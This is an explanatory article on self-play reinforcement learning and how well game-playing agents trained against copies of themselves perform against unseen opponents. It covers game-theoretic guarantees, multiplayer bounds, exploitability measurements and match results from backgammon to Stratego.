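# Self-play training and unseen opponents: when learned strategies transfer and when they fail

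## What self-play is, and what it means to generalise to new opponents

Self-play is a way to train computer programs for situations where the outcome depends on what others do, such as games, markets and traffic. The program trains with or against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or other programs that are learning at the same time. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing itself. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached expert level at backgammon the same way. In March 2016, AlphaGo, which learned Go from human experts' moves as well as self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Self-play agents for poker and for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II have also matched or beaten leading human players.

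An agent trained by self-play has only played against versions of itself. Its developers usually intend it to encounter others, such as a human champion, a rival firm's software, or an oncoming driver. Whether its training carries over to them depends on the game, the training opponents, and what "carries over" means.

### Agents, policies and the training loop

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, an agent might set the price each morning at one of a town's two petrol stations. The state is the situation it acts in, here yesterday's two prices. (In many games an agent sees only part of the state; a poker player cannot see the other hands.) The action is today's price, and the reward is the day's profit. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, for instance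 "if both stations charged 1.80 yesterday, charge 1.80 again". The environment is everything else, including the customers and the other station. The agent's objective is to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting with several agents, where each agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on all the actions, and each agent gets its own reward. If the rewards always sum to zero, as in chess, the game is zero-sum. Otherwise it is general-sum. The petrol stations play a general-sum game, since both lose from a price war and gain from high prices.

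Self-play wraps a second loop around this one. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, described it in a form that covers most variants:

1. Start with a policy that acts more or less at random, and put a copy of it in a pool.
2. Draw the opponents for the next game from the pool, according to some sampling rule.
3. Play the game and record observations, actions and rewards.
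4. Adjust the learner's policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.
5. Decide whether the new version joins the pool, and whether any old versions leave it.
6. Go back to step 2.

Self-play methods differ mostly in steps 2 and 5. In the oldest version, which Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, the pool holds only the latest policy, so the agent always faces its current self. Other methods save frozen copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and draw opponents from those. The Dota 2 team combined the two, playing 80% of games against the current policy and 20% against past ones. Prioritised fictitious self-play samples checkpoints according to the learner's record against each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two rules for this. If x is the learner's chance of beating a given checkpoint, a weight of (1 − x) raised to some power favours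 the hardest opponents, and a weight of x(1 − x) favours those of about equal strength.

### The argument, and its condition

Arguments for self-play usually start with how difficult the opponent is. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies to wrestle, block and take penalty kicks against one another. They argued that self-play supplies a "perfect curriculum" because an agent at any level faces an opponent of about its own strength, which gives it a task it can learn from. If a beginner plays only champions, or a champion plays only beginners, the result is the same whatever moves they make, so it doesn't show them which moves were better.

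The argument so far concerns the speed of learning. The claim that the agent will also do well against new opponents needs a further step, which often goes unstated. If the agent finds a trick that works only because its rival has a particular weakness, the rival learns to correct the weakness and the trick stops working. After enough rounds of this, whatever still earns reward cannot depend on any one rival's mistakes, so it should also work against a rival the agent has never met.

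Self-play can fall short in two ways. First, a rival's training removes only the weaknesses that the learner attacks, and if the rival is a copy of the learner, the two may share a weakness that neither ever tests. Second, beating each previous version need not make the learner better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose latest copy favours rock will drift to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without making overall progress. Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if it allows such cycles, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C.

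Bansal and colleagues ran into a related problem. After very long training, some of their policies did well against the type of opponent they had trained with but not against others, such as opponents from a run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a training run). *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's account of the same experiments, describes a remedy in which each agent faces several different opponents, some from policies that train in parallel and some from earlier in training. So the researchers who gave the argument its best-known form already attached the condition that rivals must differ from one another as well as improve.

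Hernandez and colleagues define the ideal policy as the one with the highest expected reward across all the policies that the other agents could follow. Nobody can compute that policy outside toy games. Self-play replaces the full set with a small pool of policies, all descended from the learner, which works only if the pool adequately represents everything else an opponent might do. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer also depends on what the agent has to achieve against opponents outside the pool.

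### Three meanings of "generalises"

In one sense, a policy generalises if it earns a good average reward against some population of opponents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of more than 80 test scenarios based on this idea. Researchers can train agents in a game world however they like, then test them with a "background population" that took no part in the training. The score is the average reward per tested agent. The weakness of any such score is that it depends on which population is chosen. Most conceivable opponents play nonsense, so an average over all of them would mainly reflect performance against nonsense play, while an average over a dozen selected opponents measures performance only against those twelve.

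A policy's floor is its lowest expected payoff across all possible opponents. Because it is a minimum rather than a mean, it needs no assumption about which opponents the policy will face. In two-player zero-sum games, a policy with the best possible floor is guaranteed to exist.

Generalising to new opponents can also mean coordinating with a stranger. The agents' interests largely coincide, but coordination is difficult because many ways of acting together are equally good. Two cars that learn together may settle on passing each other on the right, while another pair may settle on the left. The cars in each pair pass each other safely, but a car from the first pair crashes into a car from the second. Some Melting Pot scenarios test whether a few trained agents, placed among a majority of strangers, can act on the strangers' conventions without retraining.

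A policy can have any one of these properties and lack the other two.

A car that always keeps right does well on average on a road where 95 of every 100 oncoming drivers do the same. But it has no guaranteed minimum performance, because it collides with the other five. It also cannot coordinate with them, because it never changes course in response to what they do.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that a policy can guarantee a floor and still do badly against a particular opponent and on average across a population. With the prison terms that Zhang and colleagues use, each suspect serves seven years if both confess and two years if both deny. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other serves eight. An agent that always confesses never serves more than seven years a round, and no other policy guarantees this. But if it plays ten rounds against a copycat, which denies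 at first and then repeats the agent's previous move, it serves one year in the first round and seven in each of the other nine, for a total of 64. Two suspects who kept denying would serve 20 each. The agent's average in a population of copycats is therefore also poor.

An agent can also coordinate well with strangers yet have no floor on its performance, and it can do badly on average. Suppose a car watches the oncoming driver and moves to the matching side. It safely passes every stranger who picks a side and keeps to it, whether that side is left or right. But a driver who wants a collision can swerve late and hit it every time, so the car's performance has no floor, and on a road full of such drivers its average is terrible.

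Much confusion about self-play comes from treating evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. A run of victories over professionals supports the claim that an agent performs well on average against professionals. It does not establish a minimum level of performance against every opponent, and it is not evidence about how well the agent coordinates with partners.

### Why a learning opponent is a moving target

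Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each result. Another learner breaks that assumption because, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) put it in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, "the learning target moves". Say both petrol stations charged 1.80 yesterday. If the rival usually stays at 1.80, cutting to 1.70 today brings in 800 euros. A month later, the rival's program has learned to cut as well, so the same price in the same state brings in 400, even though nothing about petrol or customers has changed.

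Their survey sorts the ways algorithms handle this problem into five groups, from crude to elaborate. The first group ignores it and treats the other agents as fixed. The second forgets, by giving recent experience more weight than old. The third prepares responses to a set list of opponent types, and the fourth builds a model of the opponent during play. The fifth also allows for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the algorithm.

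Self-play can partly remedy non-stationarity by using saved copies of the learner as opponents. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the learner faces an ordinary stationary problem while it plays against these copies. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play in a similar way, with one side's policy staying fixed while the other adapts to it, after which they swap. The remedy is only partial because the pool of opponents changes as new copies enter it.

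### Q-learning in one update

Q-learning is among the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, and economists have used it for much of their work on pricing algorithms. In its tabular form the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the total reward, from now on, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the rule for changing it. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, finds itself in state s′, and sets

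Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new experience against the old estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, is the present worth of one unit of reward that arrives one step later.

On the morning after both stations charged 1.80, the table's entry for "charge 1.70" is 50, with profit counted in hundreds of euros. The agent charges 1.70 and earns 8. The new state is "we charged 1.70, they charged 1.80", and the highest entry in that row is 40. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket comes to 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44, so the entry for "charge 1.70" in the original state falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 44 = 49.4.

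The estimate fell even though the day's profit was high, because the rival tends to retaliate after a price cut, which makes the state that follows worth less. In this way, the table can come to encode the threat of a price war. The step is also small: if the bracket stayed at 44, the agent would need about seven visits to this entry to close half the gap. With ten possible prices per station, the table has 100 states and 1,000 entries, and each update changes only one entry, so convergence is slow.

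The agent also has to explore, which means visiting entries that look bad in case they are not. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares this to trying a new route to the supermarket. It will probably take longer today, but you may find a shorter way that you can use for years. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random one in a small fraction ε of cases, for example 10%.

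Watkins and Dayan proved that the values in the table converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The proof requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, that the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, and that the probabilities governing the world stay fixed. The theorem applies against a rival that sets prices by a fixed rule based on yesterday's prices, but not against a rival that is also learning, so whether two Q-learners converge has to be tested by simulation.

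### Frozen policies and continued learning

After training, the owner can freeze the policy or let it keep learning. In Q-learning, freezing the policy means setting α to zero and stopping exploration, so the agent only looks up the best entry for each state. If learning continues, the agent keeps updating its policy during real use, based on rewards from real customers or opponents.

A frozen policy can still respond to its opponent. The copycat in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, follows one fixed rule, but its behaviour depends entirely on the other player. However, a frozen policy cannot acquire a response that its rule does not already contain. Leibo and colleagues do not let agents learn during testing, so the scores measure what the agents learned in training. For an agent that keeps learning, the first encounter matters less than how quickly it recovers from a bad one and how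 much it loses while experimenting. Other players also face an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

### Robust for whom

In all three senses, a strategy's robustness is measured by the reward of the agent that follows it, so a robust strategy may do well at the expense of the unfamiliar agents it meets. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest separately measuring how the background population fares when the tested agents arrive.

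Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They sustained the high prices by punishing any cut for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The finding held when the researchers varied costs, demand, the number of firms and the degree of uncertainty. This shows that the outcome is robust across markets, which is a weaker result than showing that a trained policy is robust against unfamiliar opponents. If the trained policies also kept prices high against unfamiliar rivals, they would generalise better, but buyers would be worse off, and no agent's reward includes the buyers' losses.

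## What game theory guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

In two-player zero-sum games, self-play provably prepares an agent for unseen opponents if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The learned policy's worst-case expected payoff is then at least as high as that of any other policy. Many of the problems with self-play in other games arise because one step of this proof fails.

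### The minimax theorem

Call the players Row and Column, and write u(x, y) for Row's expected payoff when Row plays strategy x and Column plays strategy y. Column's payoff is −u(x, y). A strategy may be mixed, meaning that it picks among actions at random with set probabilities. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many actions has a number v, its value, for which

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v

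On the left, Row commits to a strategy first and Column replies with whatever hurts Row most. On the right, Column commits first. The two sides are equal, so committing first is no disadvantage as long as the player may randomise. Row therefore has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, even one who knows the whole strategy but can't predict its random draws, and no strategy guarantees more than v.

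Take a game in which Row's payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If Row plays Row 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 1 against Column 1 and 1 − 2p against Column 2. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/5. Playing Row 1 with that probability guarantees Row an expected payoff of 0.2, which is the value of the game.

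Suppose Row trains against a partner who plays the two columns equally often. Row 1 earns 0.5 on average against this partner and Row 2 earns nothing, so the best response is always to play Row 1. That strategy earns more than twice the value of the game against this partner, but against an opponent who always plays Column 2 it earns −1, the lowest payoff in the table. The equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 against both opponents. This is 0.3 less than the best response earns against the training partner, but the equilibrium strategy never averages less than 0.2 against any opponent.

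### The floor of a policy that is only near equilibrium

Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium. It may reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, a pair (x, y) in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. The floor then follows in four steps:

1. Column cannot gain more than ε by changing, and whatever Column gains Row loses. So x earns at least u(x, y) − ε against any opponent.
2. Row cannot gain more than ε by changing, so Row's best reply to y earns at most u(x, y) + ε.
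3. By the minimax theorem, Row's best reply to any strategy earns at least v. With step 2, this means that u(x, y) is at least v − ε.
4. Putting steps 1 and 3 together, x earns at least v − 2ε against anyone.

Suppose training in the game above stops with Row playing Row 1 with probability 0.45 and Column playing Column 1 with probability 2/5. Row earns 0.2 and cannot improve. Column could gain 0.1 by always playing Column 2, so ε is 0.1. The derivation guarantees Row at least 0, but Row's actual worst-case payoff is 0.1.

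MacQueen (2023) points out in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* that two more properties make these games especially well suited to self-play. All equilibria give a player the same payoff, and they are exchangeable, meaning that Row's strategy from one equilibrium and Column's from another also form an equilibrium. It therefore doesn't matter if the rival's program comes from a different training run that reached a different equilibrium.

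In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff but not large wins, because it is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Agents that play these strategies still often beat humans, which Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute in *Securing Equal Share* to the many mistakes people make in complicated games.

### Average policies and last policies

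Many proofs that self-play converges are about the average of all the policies a learner used during training. They rely on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the single best action in every round against the same opponent moves. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero or below, whatever the opponent does. If both players in a zero-sum game use one, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

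The current policy may never approach an equilibrium. In the game above, a learner might alternate between long spells of Row 1 and longer spells of Row 2, in a ratio of two to three. Its average strategy is then the equilibrium strategy, with a floor of 0.2, while its current policy always has a floor of −1. Something like this happens with multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that raises the probability of actions that have had high payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) recounts Bailey and Piliouras's 2018 discovery that two such learners drift away from a mixed equilibrium and towards the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have almost no probability.

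Whether self-play converges can depend on small details of the training loop, such as the order of updates. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which two copies of one algorithm converge to a single equilibrium if they update in turn. If they update simultaneously from the same starting point, their current strategies permanently stay a fixed distance from equilibrium. Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess (a version with hidden pieces), uses a closely related algorithm, alternating predictive regret matching⁺, in its equilibrium solver. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nobody has a general proof that this algorithm converges, either on average or in its last policy.

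A theorem about the average policy does not guarantee a minimum payoff for the final checkpoint. Developers can keep the guarantee by deploying the average, which in a game with many moves means drawing one of the saved policies at random before each game and playing it to the end. They can also choose an algorithm whose last policy converges. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for converting algorithms whose average policy converges into ones whose last policy does.

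### Where the proof breaks

In the simplest failure, two players each pick a or b, and each earns 1 if the picks match and 0 if they don't. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use this game to pair a player that learned a in one self-play run with a player that learned b in another. Each earned 1 per round in training, but they earn 0 when paired.

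The derivation fails at step 1. Column still cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, but in a game of shared interests this does not limit how much Row loses if Column leaves anyway. Imprecise training does not explain the failure, because "both play a" and "both play b" are exact equilibria, with ε equal to zero.

Row can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 per round against any opponent by tossing a coin to choose each move. But self-play gives it little reason to do so, because its training partner is also rewarded for matching, and a coin toss would halve both players' payoffs. Independently trained agents have the same difficulty with conventions in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

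Once there is a third player, an equilibrium strategy can fail against unseen opponents even in a zero-sum game. Ge and colleagues discuss a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the third player loses 1. "Everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1" are both equilibria, but an agent that learned the first loses 1 every round against two opponents who learned the second. Randomising helps less than in the coordination game. The highest expected payoff a player can guarantee is −½, although the game is symmetric and an equal share would be 0.

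Ge and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with no information about its opponents cannot reliably get its equal share in such games. They prove that even an agent that observes its opponents can fail in the worst case if the opponents play different strategies from one another or adapt to work against it.

### When self-play is safe with many players

Self-play programs have nonetheless beaten professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that could explain such results, and first described what self-play produces in games with more than two players.

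No-regret learners then converge to coarse correlated equilibria, but not in general to Nash equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. The players' actions can be correlated, like those of drivers at a traffic light. In self-play, the correlation comes from the shared history of training.

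A deployed agent loses that history and keeps only its marginal strategy, meaning how often it played each action regardless of what the others were doing at the time. This can lower payoffs even when the agent plays with its training partners. MacQueen and Wright give a game in which Row gets 1 and Column 0 if both play a, the reverse if both play b, and each loses 1 if they differ. Playing a together half the time and b together half the time is a coarse correlated equilibrium, worth 0.5 to each player. Under the marginal strategies, each player independently chooses a or b with equal probability. Their choices then differ half the time, so the same two agents average −0.25 each.

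Against new opponents, MacQueen and Wright measure an agent's possible loss by its vulnerability:

Vul_i(s, S′) = u_i(s) − min over s′ in S′ of u_i(s_i, s′)

Here s is the set of marginal strategies, one for each player, s_i is player i's strategy, and S′ is the set of strategies that the new opponents might use. S′ can include every possible strategy or only those that other self-play runs could have learned. In the coordination game, the vulnerability is 1 − 0 = 1. The baseline u_i(s) is player i's payoff after everyone has lost the correlation, so the vulnerability does not include the fall from 0.5 to −0.25 in the last example.

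#### Games made of pairs

The result concerns polymatrix games, in which each player uses one strategy in separate two-player games against several others and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is constant-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Earlier work had shown that the marginal strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium of a constant-sum polymatrix game form a Nash equilibrium. This solves the correlation problem, but opponents a player did not train with can still lower its payoff.

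MacQueen and Wright demonstrate this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or the other. If player 0 relaxes, it loses β to each player who attacks it. If it defends, it loses nothing. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 wins β from player 2, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If they both attack player 0 or both attack each other, neither wins anything from the other.

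Suppose players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Everyone gets 0. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does player 2. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody attacks it. This is an equilibrium, and self-play could settle on it. But if player 0 then meets two new opponents who both attack it, it loses 2β. These opponents need not be spiteful, since each of them earns β. Player 0 could have avoided the loss by defending, which always earns 0, the same as it earned by relaxing in training. But because the two payoffs were equal, training gave it no reward for choosing to defend.

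The weakness shows in the pair games. The strategies of players 0 and 1 are not an equilibrium of their pair game on its own, because player 1 could gain β by attacking. Only the threat from player 2 deters player 1. MacQueen and Wright call a set of strategies γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any of its pair games, considered separately. In Offense-Defense, γ equals β.

#### The bound

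Few real games split exactly into pairs. A game is δ-close to a constant-sum polymatrix game if no player's payoff, for any combination of actions, differs by more than δ between the two. Suppose there are n players, and that in the approximating game every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium is γ-subgame stable. MacQueen and Wright then prove that the vulnerability of any marginal strategy learned by no-regret self-play, against all possible opponents, is at most

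(n − 1)γ + 2δ

The proof reuses step 1 of the two-player argument. The agent can lose at most γ in each pair game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. These losses add, so the opponents get no extra advantage from working together. Replacing the true payoffs with the approximate ones changes each of the two terms of the vulnerability by at most δ, so the total error is at most 2δ.

In a two-player zero-sum game, γ and δ are both zero and the bound reduces to the classical result. In Offense-Defense the bound is 2β, which equals the loss in the example. For the coordination game, the closest constant-sum game gives everyone a payoff of 0.5 whatever they do, so δ is 0.5, γ is 0, and the bound is 1. This is correct, but 1 is also the most anyone could lose in that game. Every game has some δ and γ, but the theorem is informative only when both are small.

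γ and δ may be small in the part of a game that matters even if they are large overall. In a card game called Bad Card, a player who stays in with a poor hand wins only if both rivals fold. The player's payoff depends on what the rivals do together, so it cannot be a sum of separate parts, one for each rival. But folding a good hand is a mistake in this game, and once MacQueen and Wright remove that option, the game splits exactly into games between pairs of players. They therefore prove a second version of the bound, in which γ and δ need only hold near the strategies that self-play learns. This version covers only opponents who also come from self-play.

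#### The test on Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play does well in multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into stable two-player games between pairs of players. Texas hold 'em is too large to check for this, so they used three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player, and one public card.

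They trained 900 sets of strategies with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for card games, starting each run from slightly different random values. They divided these into 30 groups of 30 and searched for the constant-sum polymatrix game that best fitted each group. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026 in units of the game's payoff. They played the strategies in each group against one another and recorded the largest loss. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times this loss, and 2.51 times on average, so the largest losses were roughly 0.01.

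MacQueen and Wright also found that CFR+ always came within 0.013 of a Nash equilibrium. No theorem guarantees this for three-player games, and earlier researchers had come no closer than 0.130 with a related algorithm. MacQueen's thesis reports even smaller values of δ and γ for Kuhn poker, a simpler game.

The experiment is good evidence that Leduc poker is a forgiving game for this kind of training, but the opponents were fairly similar. They all came from the same algorithm and differed only in their starting values. On a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap), the two most different members of a group were between 0.21 and 0.26 apart, and the group with the most varied play also had the largest loss. The approximating game was also fitted to the same strategies whose losses it was then used to bound. The results therefore help to explain why these agents lose little against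 each other, but they don't show how the agents would fare against a human or a program built to beat them.

### From the theorem to a trained agent

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, yet superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them. The theoretical guarantees for such games hold only if training has reached an equilibrium or come within a known distance of one. Researchers usually can't prove this for large neural networks, so they have to measure it.

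The usual measure is exploitability, which is hard to compute because it requires finding the best possible opponent. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) developed fast ways to calculate it exactly for five mid-sized games. One was Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks and can face about six million distinguishable situations. Their score is the best opponent's winnings averaged over both seats, and a score of 1 would mean that the opponent always wins.

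A solver that keeps a separate table entry for every situation reached an exploitability of 0.0004. A neural network trained by self-play for ten million steps reached about 0.14 by an approximate measure, which means the best opponent would win 57 games for every 43 it lost. The network's training method, magnetic mirror descent, rivals the best solvers when it uses a table instead of a network, so the theory behind its update rule is a poor guide to how close the network will get to equilibrium.

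The main experiment of Rudolph and colleagues also supports this. Over 7,000 training runs, deep-learning methods derived from algorithms with convergence proofs did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward and tend to cycle in their plain form. The generic methods needed careful tuning, however. They worked best with a bonus for random play between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Four of the five games resemble one another, so the ranking may not hold in other games.

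#### Policies that cannot randomise

The minimax theorem assumes that a player can use any mixed strategy, but some learning methods cannot represent one. In the game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, a frozen Q-learning agent would always play the same row in a given state. An opponent who knew its Q-table could limit its payoff to −1, and more training would not raise this to the 0.2 that a mixed strategy secures. This limitation matters much less in games such as chess, where both players see everything and move in turn, because an optimal strategy does not need to randomise.

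#### Situations that training never reached

A guaranteed minimum payoff must hold against every opponent, including those who steer the game into unfamiliar situations. To learn the equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games, an agent needs data that cover both equilibrium play and what happens when either player departs from it while the other does not. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

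*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two small games that have different equilibria but identical payoffs in every cell the data covers, so no learner could tell from the data which game it was playing. These theorems do not apply directly to self-play, which generates its own data, but self-play has a similar problem. As two copies of an agent settle into a routine, they depart from it less and less, and eventually stop producing data about what happens when they do.

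Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. In a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, they made the agent walk across a grid to place each bid, with exactly enough time for the shortest route. An agent that arrived late forfeited. The walking adds nothing to the game's strategy, so they could still compute exploitability exactly.

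Without the walk, self-play reached low exploitability. With a ten-step walk, exploitability stalled at about 4 to 6, and with a twenty-step walk it stayed at about 6 and the agents learned essentially nothing. The agents never reached some of the squares, so they never learned what those bids were worth. Both copies had the same gap, so neither could exploit it in the other.

Starting some training games from recorded positions later in the game largely solved this, but in games with hidden information it can shift the equilibrium the agent learns. Lanier and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a player cannot see the opponent's move and should judge it from the opponent's strategy. The recorded positions instead made every hidden move equally likely. When all training games began from such positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7 even with no walking involved. Starting only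 half of the games from recorded positions, and telling the agent whether each game had started from one, removed most of the error.

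## Results of self-play agents against outside opponents

When a game is too large to solve, developers usually test a self-play agent in matches against strong humans or programs that other people built. These matches provide an estimate of the agent's average result against opponents who play in ordinary ways, but little information about its worst-case result. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games against most players but always loses to the one player in 200 who knows a certain trick. Its overall win rate is then about 98.5%, and the results of a few hundred games would not be enough to distinguish it from an agent without the weakness.

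### From backgammon to Dota 2

The table lists the best-known early results. Poker winnings are in big blinds, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

| Program | Game | Training opponents | Test opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 (1990s) | Backgammon: two-player zero-sum | Its current self | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | Lost by 1 point in total |
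| Libratus (2017) | Heads-up (two-player) poker: zero-sum | Itself | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 hands | Won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Chess: two-player zero-sum | Its current self | Stockfish 8, a leading chess program | 1,000 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker: zero-sum | Copies of itself | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | Won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands |
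| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2: two teams of five, zero-sum | Its current self (80%) and past selves (20%) | OG, the reigning world champions | 2 | Won both |

Plaat recounts that AlphaGo beat two Go champions, Lee Sedol and then, in 2017, Ke Jie. AlphaZero, which also plays Go, is a purer case of self-play because it learned without human games.

Luck with the cards makes poker results noisy. Even after Pluribus's developers used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck, its average winnings had a standard error of 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands and were a little under two standard errors above zero.

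Pluribus is still the most informative of these cases, because no general theorem covers six-player poker. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strong result mainly indicates that training came fairly close to an equilibrium. With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose to unfamiliar opponents, as in the voting game. The professionals had learned poker from other people, so there was no reason to expect them to play like the five copies of itself that Pluribus had trained against. If such mismatches did great harm in poker, Pluribus would probably have lost. Its win therefore supports MacQueen and Wright's conjecture that good poker players stay in a part of the game where a mismatch does little harm. But each professional was playing for himself, as poker's rules require, and five players who cooperated against Pluribus might have done better.

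OpenAI Five provides the largest public test. After it beat OG, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days in April 2019, in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Its 42 losses came against only 29 teams, one of which reportedly won ten in a row. An earlier program for one-on-one Dota 2 beat several professionals in August 2017, but other players soon found tricks that worked against it repeatedly, such as luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that fight for each side. An agent can therefore win almost all its games and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly once they find it.

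### When the agent also searches

Most of the programs in the table do further computation during a game instead of simply playing the move their trained policy rates highest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and used its neural network to select which lines to follow. Libratus and Pluribus started from a strategy they had computed by self-play and worked out a new one during play for the situation at hand. Even TD-Gammon 2.1 examined the opponent's possible replies.

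Search can correct a policy's mistakes, especially in positions that rarely came up in training. A match result then reflects both the policy and the search, and the policy alone might be much weaker. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), for example, present their Fog of War chess program Obscuro as an advance in search, so its superhuman results are poor evidence about self-play training. The professionals who played Libratus also did not face one fixed strategy, because its software computed improvements every night, aimed at the gaps they had been probing. OpenAI Five's record is easier to interpret because it chose its actions directly from its trained network.

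### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see the positions of enemy pieces but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. The game is two-player and zero-sum, but Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states, far too many to compute an equilibrium.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego entirely by self-play and chose its moves without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 50 ranked matches against top human players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, over two weeks in April 2022. DeepNash earned a rating of 1799 and placed third in that year's ranking, behind players rated 1868 and 1831. According to Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’*, it won 84% of its games against top humans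 and 97% against other programs. It was tested against eight existing Stratego bots.

*This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) describes a newer program, Ataraxos, as the first AI system to defeat top-ranked human players by a large margin. Its main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Its developers' match archive records 15 wins for Ataraxos, one loss and four draws. With only one loss in 16 decisive games, there is little doubt that Ataraxos was stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the games were independent, 15 wins in 20 would be compatible with a true win rate between about 51% and 91%.

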